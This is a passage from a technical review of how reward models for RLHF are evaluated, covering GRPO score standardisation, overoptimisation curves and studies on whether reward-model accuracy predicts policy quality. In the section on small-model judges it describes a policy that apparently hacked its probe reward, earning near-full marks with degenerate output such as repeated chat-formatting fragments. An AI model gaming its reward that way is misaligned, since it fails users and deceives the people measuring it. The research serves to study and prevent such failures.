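where A(y) is the average advantage of y in groups drawn from π itself. For the faulty response with a reference probability of 0.0001, solving this equation at β = 0.1 gives a share of about 90% with groups of two and 99% with very large groups. These shares are the same whether the faulty response leads by 1 point or by 0.001. With the ordinary objective, a lead of 0.001 would leave its probability almost unchanged. GRPO would take a long time to get there, since a group of eight contains the faulty response less than 0.1% of the time at first and every other group has only ties.

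Standardising removes one cause of slow training, because the gradient no longer shrinks in proportion to the spread of the scores. But it also makes small, unreliable differences count as much as large ones. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, a study of language models that make recommendations, shows that every group without a complete tie gets exactly the same total weight, measured as the sum of its squared advantages.

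In an example from *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), seven of eight responses tie and the eighth scores higher by the smallest possible step. Its advantage is 2.47, the same as one right answer would get among seven wrong ones.

*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related lower bound on the noise in GRPO's gradient estimate for a prompt. The bound is inversely proportional to the reward variance. Learned rewards are especially prone to this problem because their scores are rarely exactly equal and often differ by meaningless amounts. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), removing the division by the standard deviation improved both the quality and the diversity of responses with a Bradley-Terry-style reward, but made little difference when the rewards were sparse and free of noise.

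Developers can choose how to treat the spread of scores within a group. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that Dr. GRPO subtracts only the mean, which keeps the size of the gaps. In *From Absolute to Relative*, Niu, He and colleagues (2026) replace the scores with evenly spaced ranks within the group. On writing tasks, this improved results in most domains with two existing reward models. Ranks protect training from erratic score scales, but they give a trivial difference between two paraphrases the same weight as a serious mistake.

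Neither choice helps when the reward model can't distinguish the responses. In *GRRM*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that language models scoring translations one at a time often gave the top score to several candidates of clearly different quality, which leaves GRPO with no signal. Scoring the candidates together raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking accuracy from 51% to 89% on a test set of idioms, slang and specialist terms.

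### An accurate judge with nearly constant scores

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) offers a possible example of an accurate reward that trains a model poorly. The study used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter model to answer science questions. The reward was a weighted average of judgements on criteria written for each question. Most of the judges were probes, which are small classifiers that use a frozen language model's internal representation to estimate the probability that a response meets a criterion. One judge instead wrote out a yes or no for each criterion.

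The researchers measured how well each type of judge agreed with GPT-4o's labels on a fixed set of responses, using macro-F1, a score between 0 and 1 that gives both labels equal weight. They then trained policies using judges of each type as rewards, and had GPT-4o score the policies. The last two columns describe the judges' rewards at the training step used for the comparison.

| Judge | Agreement on fixed responses | Policy's score | Average reward | Standard deviation within groups |
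|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 | Not reported | Not reported |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 | 0.911 | 0.032 |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 | Not reported | Not reported |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 | 1.000 | 0.0005 |
| 8B written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 | 0.706 | 0.102 |

The untrained policy scored 0.232, and training with each judge raised that score. But the most accurate probe produced the worst of the five trained policies, and the 1.7B probe produced the best. Xie and colleagues suggest that the 8B probe's nearly constant scores gave GRPO too little variation to learn from.

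That explanation is incomplete, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. A spread of 0.0005 produces advantages as large as a spread of 0.032, unless the software adds a sizeable constant to the divisor. More likely, differences this small are mostly noise, which the division amplifies.

Reward hacking could also explain the result. The researchers measured the spread after 800 training steps, when the policy had already adapted to the 8B probe. By then the probe was giving almost every response full marks, while GPT-4o gave the policy about half. One response that GPT-4o scored 0 contained repeated fragments of chat formatting. The uniform scores may therefore be a result of the policy exploiting the probe, rather than the original cause of its poor training.

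The samples are also small. The figures for spread come from eight groups of four responses per judge, and the policy scores from 100 questions and one training run per judge. The 95% intervals for the policies trained with the 1.7B and 8B probes are 0.573 to 0.708 and 0.432 to 0.575, so they barely overlap, and they don't include variation between training runs. The judges learned from labels on individual criteria, so the study doesn't test pairwise training directly. Repeating the runs with several seeds and measuring the spread on the initial policy's responses, before training, would help separate low variance from reward hacking.

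## Does reward-model accuracy predict the resulting policy?

Developers compare reward models by accuracy because it is quick to measure. Running RewardBench 2 on a reward model with 8 billion parameters takes about eight minutes, whereas testing how good a policy the model produces requires a full training run and then an evaluation. Accuracy is a useful substitute for that test only if accurate reward models tend to produce good policies.

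Researchers disagree about whether a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the resulting policy, partly because they have measured different things. Studies measure accuracy as agreement with human votes, with known correct answers, or with another reward model that stands in for people. They obtain the policy through best-of-n, PPO or DPO, and evaluate it with a benchmark, a crowd of users or the stand-in model. Most of the studies summarise their results as a correlation, which is 1 if policy quality rises with accuracy along a straight line, 0 if there is no linear relation, and negative if more accurate reward models tend to produce worse policies. A Spearman correlation is the same calculation applied to ranks.

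### Optimising against a stand-in

Collecting enough human labels for experiments on this question would be too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the labellers with a "gold" reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project, and treated its score as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of those pairs, then optimised against these models with best-of-n and PPO and tracked the gold score.

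The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the trained model's own score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. For best-of-n, the divergence is about log n − 1 when n is large. The curves that fitted the gold score were

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

with separate values of α and β for each method. If the gold scores of responses are normally distributed, a perfect reward model would gain roughly in proportion to d, because its gain and d both grow roughly as √(log n). So α reflects how much of that gain the reward model captures early on, and β how quickly its errors take over. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for instance, the peak comes at a divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 draws. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to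 n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

PPO used far more divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so equal divergence doesn't mean equal optimisation. The two methods looked much more alike when the gold score was plotted against the trained reward model's score, and PPO reached a higher peak gold score.

Held-out performance was informative about the resulting policy in this setting. Larger reward models and more training data generally gave higher gold scores, and reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. The researchers also found weak evidence for their suspicion that two reward models with the same validation loss would withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size and amount of data.

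These conditions favour prediction from a single number, because the reward models all came from one family and learned from noiseless labels, and α and β both changed smoothly with model size. In general, one number can't determine two coefficients, and reward models from different developers can differ in many more ways than size.

### Ten reward models, each in turn as gold

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on about 105,000 preference pairs, flipping a different share of the labels for each to vary label quality. Each model served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as imperfect versions of it, which gave 90 combinations. They measured accuracy as the share of RewardBench pairs that a reward model ordered the same way as the gold model.

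The outcome measure was the gain in gold score from optimising the imperfect reward model, divided by the gain from optimising the gold model directly. The paper calls this ratio "regret", but higher values are better. The ratio's Spearman correlation with reward-model accuracy was 0.75 for best-of-1,280 and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty.

Accuracy predicts policy quality better than the paper suggests when it calls the relationship weak. For each gold model, the paper also checked how the policy from the most accurate of the other nine reward models ranked among the nine policies. The average of one divided by that rank was 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO, against 0.31 for a reward model picked at random. But "weak" does describe the scatter. Accuracy accounts for a little over half of the variance in outcomes for best-of-n and about 40% for PPO, and reward models with similar accuracy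 often produced policies of quite different quality.

A simple model shows when accuracy would be enough. Suppose that each score equals the true reward plus independent noise, and that both are normally distributed. Let ρ be the correlation between score and true reward among responses to one prompt. Picking the highest score then gains ρ times as much true reward as picking the truly best response, for every n. A random pair comes out in the right order with probability a = ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π. Solving for ρ gives

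share of the possible gain = sin(π(a − ½))

A reward model with 60% accuracy would capture 31% of the possible gain, rising to 59% at 70% accuracy, 81% at 80%, and 95% at 90%. Under these assumptions, accuracy on the policy's own responses perfectly predicts best-of-n performance, and the true reward never falls as n grows.

Wen and colleagues used the same noise model to predict how far the score would overstate the gold reward, and found outliers. With one gold model, the gold score hardly dropped as n increased, but with another it dropped noticeably for nearly every reward model, including some about as accurate as those in the first case. Independent normal noise can't cause such a drop, so the errors must have been concentrated among the highest-scoring responses, as in the earlier example of a reward model that favoured the worst 1%.

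### Which test pairs predict best

In the same study, accuracy was not consistently more predictive when the test responses came from the policy that the reward model would be used with, although theory suggests drawing them from that policy. With those responses, the Spearman correlation was 0.64 for best-of-n and 0.65 for PPO, compared with 0.75 and 0.61 for RewardBench's original responses, which came from many models.

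The quality of the responses mattered more. For best-of-n, the most predictive pairs had a middle-ranking preferred response and a low-ranking rejected one. For PPO, they had a high-ranking preferred response and a middle-ranking rejected one. The paper attributes this difference to PPO pushing the policy further, which makes PPO depend more on how the reward model orders very good responses.

The choice of prompts mattered too. In best-of-n, results on maths prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on maths prompts, but only 0.24 with accuracy on coding prompts. PPO showed no such pattern, and its maths results had a correlation of only 0.15 with accuracy on maths. The authors suggest that different kinds of prompts influence one another during training. As GPT-4o rewrote more of the test prompts, the correlation for PPO steadily weakened, while simple paraphrasing had less effect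 on best-of-n.

Comparing five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation only slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. With a fixed number of responses to score, more responses per prompt generally worked better than more prompts. But with a fixed budget of noisy pairwise labels, the advantage for best-of-n faded quickly and PPO showed no significant benefit.

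Expected calibration error measures how far the preference probabilities implied by score gaps are from the observed frequencies. It correlated only weakly with the outcome, at 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO. The best-of-n result is unsurprising, since only the order of the scores matters there. The PPO result is less informative about ordinary reinforcement learning, because these runs had no KL penalty to balance against the scale of the scores.

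### When moderate accuracy did best

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used PPO to train three sizes of T5, an older language model, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. Separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness, and the researchers varied their accuracy by stopping their training at different points. Three independent reward models then judged the policies. In each case, the best policy came from a reward model of moderate accuracy.

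The main problem is that the judges were hardly more accurate than the best reward models under test. The judges' accuracies were 69.6% for relevance, 77.8% for factuality and 70.9% for completeness, while the most accurate reward models reached about 69%, 77% and 70%. A policy could therefore get a low mark because of the judge's errors as easily as because of its own.

Picking the best of many runs also favours moderate accuracy. If ten reward models are equally good for training and their policies' scores differ only by chance, there is a 90% probability that the top policy comes from a reward model other than the most accurate one. Establishing a paradox would require repeated runs in which the most accurate reward model reliably did worse.

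The design also fails to separate accuracy from other properties. Longer training can change the size and spread of scores, and both can affect PPO. For relevance, the best reward model's scores varied more than those of the most accurate one, which fits Razin and colleagues' work on reward variance, but for factuality they varied less. The study also measured binary classification accuracy, which may not reflect how well a reward model ranks several answers to the same question. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they used one dataset, one family of language models and one reward-model architecture. Their results show that the most accurate checkpoint is not always the best choice, but they are poor evidence that developers should aim for moderate accuracy.

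### Human votes on the trained policies

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used human votes to compare the trained policies instead of relying on a stand-in. They had nine popular reward models each score 16 responses that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had written to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, they labelled the highest-scoring response as preferred and a response of random rank as rejected. They used DPO to train the same Llama model on each of the nine resulting datasets, then put the policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous answers. They collected 12,190 votes over six days.

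Among the measures the team calculated from an existing set of 16,038 human votes, pairwise accuracy best predicted how well the policies performed. The benchmark's highest overall correlation with the policies' scores was 0.77. A reward model's ability to rank 20 language models correctly had almost no correlation with the outcome. That makes sense here, because both responses in every DPO pair came from the same model, so being able to tell strong models from weak ones would not help to separate them.

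A reward model's worst-case performance predicted the resulting policy's performance better than its average performance did. The researchers standardised each reward model's scores in six categories, such as coding and maths, and summarised them using different quantiles. When they used accuracy scores and a low quantile, which is close to the score in the reward model's worst category, the correlation reached 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit any area where its reward model is weak.

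The performance of the same nine policies correlated negatively with their reward models' scores on RewardBench, the benchmark that Wen and colleagues had used. But Frick and colleagues had picked reward models that already did well on RewardBench, and the remaining differences among high scorers may reflect quirks of the test more than quality. The result doesn't mean that a developer should prefer a reward model with a low RewardBench score.

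The policies' Arena scores were also close together, ranging from 1172 to 1216, with intervals of about 10 points either side. The untrained model scored 1178. On the usual Elo scale, a 44-point lead means winning about 56% of the time. Accuracy therefore helped to predict fairly small differences, which is harder than separating good reward models from useless ones.

### Best-of-n and PPO with the same reward models

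In most categories of RewardBench 2, a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing gives 25%. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models in best-of-16 selection on seven other tests of maths, coding, knowledge and instruction following. The models' average RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their performance on these tests. Scores in the factuality category were the best single predictor.

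The team drew the responses from a fairly weak language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, because stronger models gave correct answers so often that it mattered much less which response a reward model chose. Reward-model accuracy is therefore likely to predict less on the same tests when a developer's policy is strong.

They also used 17 of the reward models for PPO, starting from the same Tulu model, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training. Nine of the reward models came from the same line of models as the policy and had trained on similar prompts. Their RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but the policies they produced all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. Three deliberately bad reward models, trained on flipped preferences, produced policies scoring 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0.

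The published scores of the 17 reward models imply the following correlations with RewardBench 2.

| Reward models | Number | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| All except the least accurate | 16 | 0.87 | 0.21 |
| Same lineage and similar prompts | 12 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| The nine good ones among those 12 | 9 | 0.72 | −0.26 |

For PPO, one very bad reward model accounts for most of the correlation between reward-model accuracy and policy performance in the full set. Among the 12 models with matching lineage and prompts, the correlation is high, and it is still 0.88 without the worst one. But accuracy mainly separates bad reward models from adequate ones, and it doesn't help to choose among the nine good ones.

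Part of that plateau may come from how the team reported results. They took the best intermediate checkpoint across several training settings, which hides any later decline from overoptimisation. A careful developer with a trustworthy test would choose a policy the same way, but a developer who trains for a fixed time without such a test could see larger differences between reward models.

The reward model's lineage had a large effect on the policy. Three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest RewardBench 2 scores of the 17, between 69.4 and 72.9, and the best results in best-of-16, but their PPO policies scored only 54.5 to 56.4. One of them improved the policy by less than half a point, while a Tulu-based model with a benchmark score of 49.8 improved it by six points. Changing the KL penalty didn't remove the gap. Two Tulu-based reward models trained only on a different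 set of prompts also produced worse policies than the nine, with scores of 57.0 and 58.5.

The cause is unclear. Malik and colleagues found that reward models tend to score text from their own base model slightly higher, but they did not show that this explains the PPO results. The evidence on lineage comes from only three reward models and one starting policy, but it is still a serious warning, because picking the top model on the benchmark would have led to one of the worst policies. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model instead of using the published model directly.

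### Agreement between prompts and within them

A reward model can match human judgments of which prompts get good answers and still fail to pick the best answer to a given prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, March 2026) measured how much this can matter. In this audit, GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. GPT-5 was a prompted judge, not a trained reward model, but its task was the same as a reward model's in best-of-4 selection.

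Across all responses, the judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores. Selecting responses by the judge's scores achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over random choice. The judge picked the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

Landesberg split each score into the average for its prompt and the response's difference from that average. Only the differences matter for selection, and their correlation between the judge's scores and the reference scores was 0.27. Prompt averages accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores. Weighted by these shares, agreement within prompts contributes only about 0.06 of the overall correlation of 0.47.

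Landesberg then compared five judges on 500 of the prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

The last two columns are nearly equal, as the normal-noise model predicts. Five judges are too few to confirm that model, but the match suggests that correlation within prompts is a reasonable quick estimate of the gain from best-of-n. The overall correlation overestimated that gain for every judge.

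Test sets with easy comparisons are misleading in a similar way. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad response to each prompt, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and the share of the gain rose from 21% to 67%, although the judge had not become any better at choosing among similar responses.

Ties were another cause of the poor selection. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave equal scores to 67% of pairs. On a separate set of 7,000 pairs, asking it to compare two responses directly reduced ties from 60% to 4% and raised the share of the possible gain it achieved from 21% to 61%. But these were choices between only two responses, and 500 of the pairs were easy. In a stricter best-of-4 test that compared every pair, both judges tested did worse with pairwise comparison than when they scored each response separately. Trained reward models give continuous scores that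 rarely tie, so pairwise comparison has less room to improve their selection.

### How far to trust the correlations

Most of these correlations come from very few reward models. The table gives approximate 95% intervals, counting each reward model as one independent observation.

| Study and use | Reward models | Correlation | Approximate interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, best-of-n | 10 | 0.75 | 0.23 to 0.94 |
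| Wen and colleagues, PPO | 10 | 0.61 | −0.03 to 0.90 |
| Frick and colleagues, DPO | 9 | 0.77 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
| Malik and colleagues, best-of-n | 113 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Malik and colleagues, PPO | 17 | 0.72 | 0.37 to 0.89 |

Only the best-of-n result from RewardBench 2 is precise, and its interval is probably too narrow because many of the 113 models share a base model or training data. The other intervals overlap so much that the studies don't clearly contradict one another. A true correlation of 0.75 would fit every row except the RewardBench 2 best-of-n result.

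The 90 combinations in the study by Wen and colleagues come from only ten policies, so they are not 90 independent observations. Each policy is tested in nine combinations and serves as the standard of comparison in nine more, so one unlucky PPO run affects 18 of the 90 points. Two reward models also agree equally often whichever is gold, so there are at most 45 distinct accuracies. The result is also unstable. In the paper's later comparison of KL penalties with the same reward models, the Spearman correlation for PPO without a penalty was 0.48 instead of 0.61.

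Trying many predictors on a small sample can also produce a high correlation by chance. Frick and colleagues compared seven measures in seven categories of human votes. With 49 independent measures that had no real connection to the outcome, there would still be about a 30% chance that at least one reached a correlation of 0.77 across nine policies. Their measures overlap, which lowers that chance, and accuracy did well across categories rather than in just one. The finding that accuracy is useful is therefore more secure than the exact coefficient or the gain from 0.77 to 0.80 with worst-case scores.

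Correlations between accuracy and policy quality also shrink when the reward models are similar. For example, if the correlation were 0.87 over a wide range of accuracies, it would be about 0.40 among reward models whose accuracies were only a quarter as spread out, with the same scatter around the line. In further best-of-n tests, Wen and colleagues found a lower correlation among reward models trained on different amounts of data than among those built on different base models, and they suggest that the first group may have been too similar. A developer choosing between several good reward models is comparing accuracies within a narrow range, so the high correlations overstate how much accuracy will help. They are more relevant to checking whether a new reward model works at all, because its accuracy could fall anywhere in the wide range.

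Range restriction may not fully explain the drop in correlation in RewardBench 2's PPO results. It would reduce the correlation from 0.88 among the 12 matching models to about 0.5 among the nine good ones, but the observed value was −0.26, with an interval of roughly −0.79 to 0.49. PPO results had probably levelled off as well.

Gold reward models introduce their own bias. A gold model gives every response one score, so its preferences contain no cycles and no disagreement between groups of people. It may also make the same errors as the reward models under test. All ten reward models in the study by Wen and colleagues shared a base model and most of their labels. If a policy produces poor responses that both the gold model and the reward model score highly, the experiment will record an improvement. Human votes avoid this problem, but voters can prefer an attractive style to a correct answer,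 and separating similar policies takes many comparisons.

### Changing the loss or the data

A September 2026 comparison suggests that the choice of loss can matter very little when the labels are good. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) trained a small ranker to choose which of 64 responses was closest to what a particular user had written. They changed only the loss, keeping the data and the 2.8-million-parameter network fixed.

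The experiments compared six losses on nine datasets: a squared loss on individual responses, two pairwise losses including Bradley-Terry, and three losses that use the ranking of the whole set. No loss was best on every dataset. On any one dataset, the gap between the best and worst was at most 0.012 on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 1. Bradley-Terry and the squared loss never differed by more than 0.005.

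The theory gives a reason to expect such close results. Every label came from one numerical score, so the labels contained no cycles or disagreements, and the ranker was trained on the same kind of 64-response sets it later chose from. Under these conditions, a ranker trained with any reasonable loss should learn nearly the same order. The experiment used one random seed and a task unlike ordinary preference learning, so it doesn't show that losses are interchangeable when the training data are noisy human comparisons.

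The training data made a larger difference. Four general-purpose reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters captured at most 23% of the possible best-of-64 gain on any dataset, and on two datasets even the best of them did worse than a single draw. The small ranker beat all four on every dataset. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned one of the large models on the same task, it outperformed the ranker. The general models were trained to score overall quality, but the task was to match a user's style. A consistent loss can't correct for training on the wrong preferences.

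### Measurements for each use

For best-of-n, a developer can usually test the selection directly by drawing several responses per prompt from the policy that will be used, getting trusted labels for them, and measuring how much of the possible gain the reward model captures at the intended n. Frick and colleagues plot this for every n up to 32, which also shows whether quality starts to fall as n grows. It did fall for many reward models on a set of coding problems. If labels are scarce, pairwise accuracy or correlation within prompts is a good substitute, as long as the test responses are as similar to each other in quality as the real candidates are.

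A test for thresholds should pool responses to many prompts and label each response as acceptable or not. It should report the rates of false acceptance and false rejection at the chosen cut-off, ideally for each type of prompt separately. Overall correlation, which was misleading for best-of-n in Landesberg's audit, is closer to what a threshold requires. Some standard measures hide differences in offset between prompts, which affect thresholds. Frick and colleagues, for example, report how well scores separate correct from incorrect answers, but they first rescale the scores for each prompt to run from 0 to 1, which removes those differences.

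For reinforcement learning, accuracy is most useful as a first filter to remove bad reward models. The developer should then check that the reward model comes from the same lineage as the policy and was trained on similar prompts, and measure its accuracy on strong responses as well as typical ones. The spread of scores on the initial policy's responses helps predict how fast training will go. Good best-of-n results cannot replace a training run, as the Llama-based reward models showed. The most direct test is to do a short run with each of the few remaining candidates and have people or a separate trusted grader judge the policy at several points. Repeating at least one run with a different seed shows how much of the difference between candidates is due to chance.
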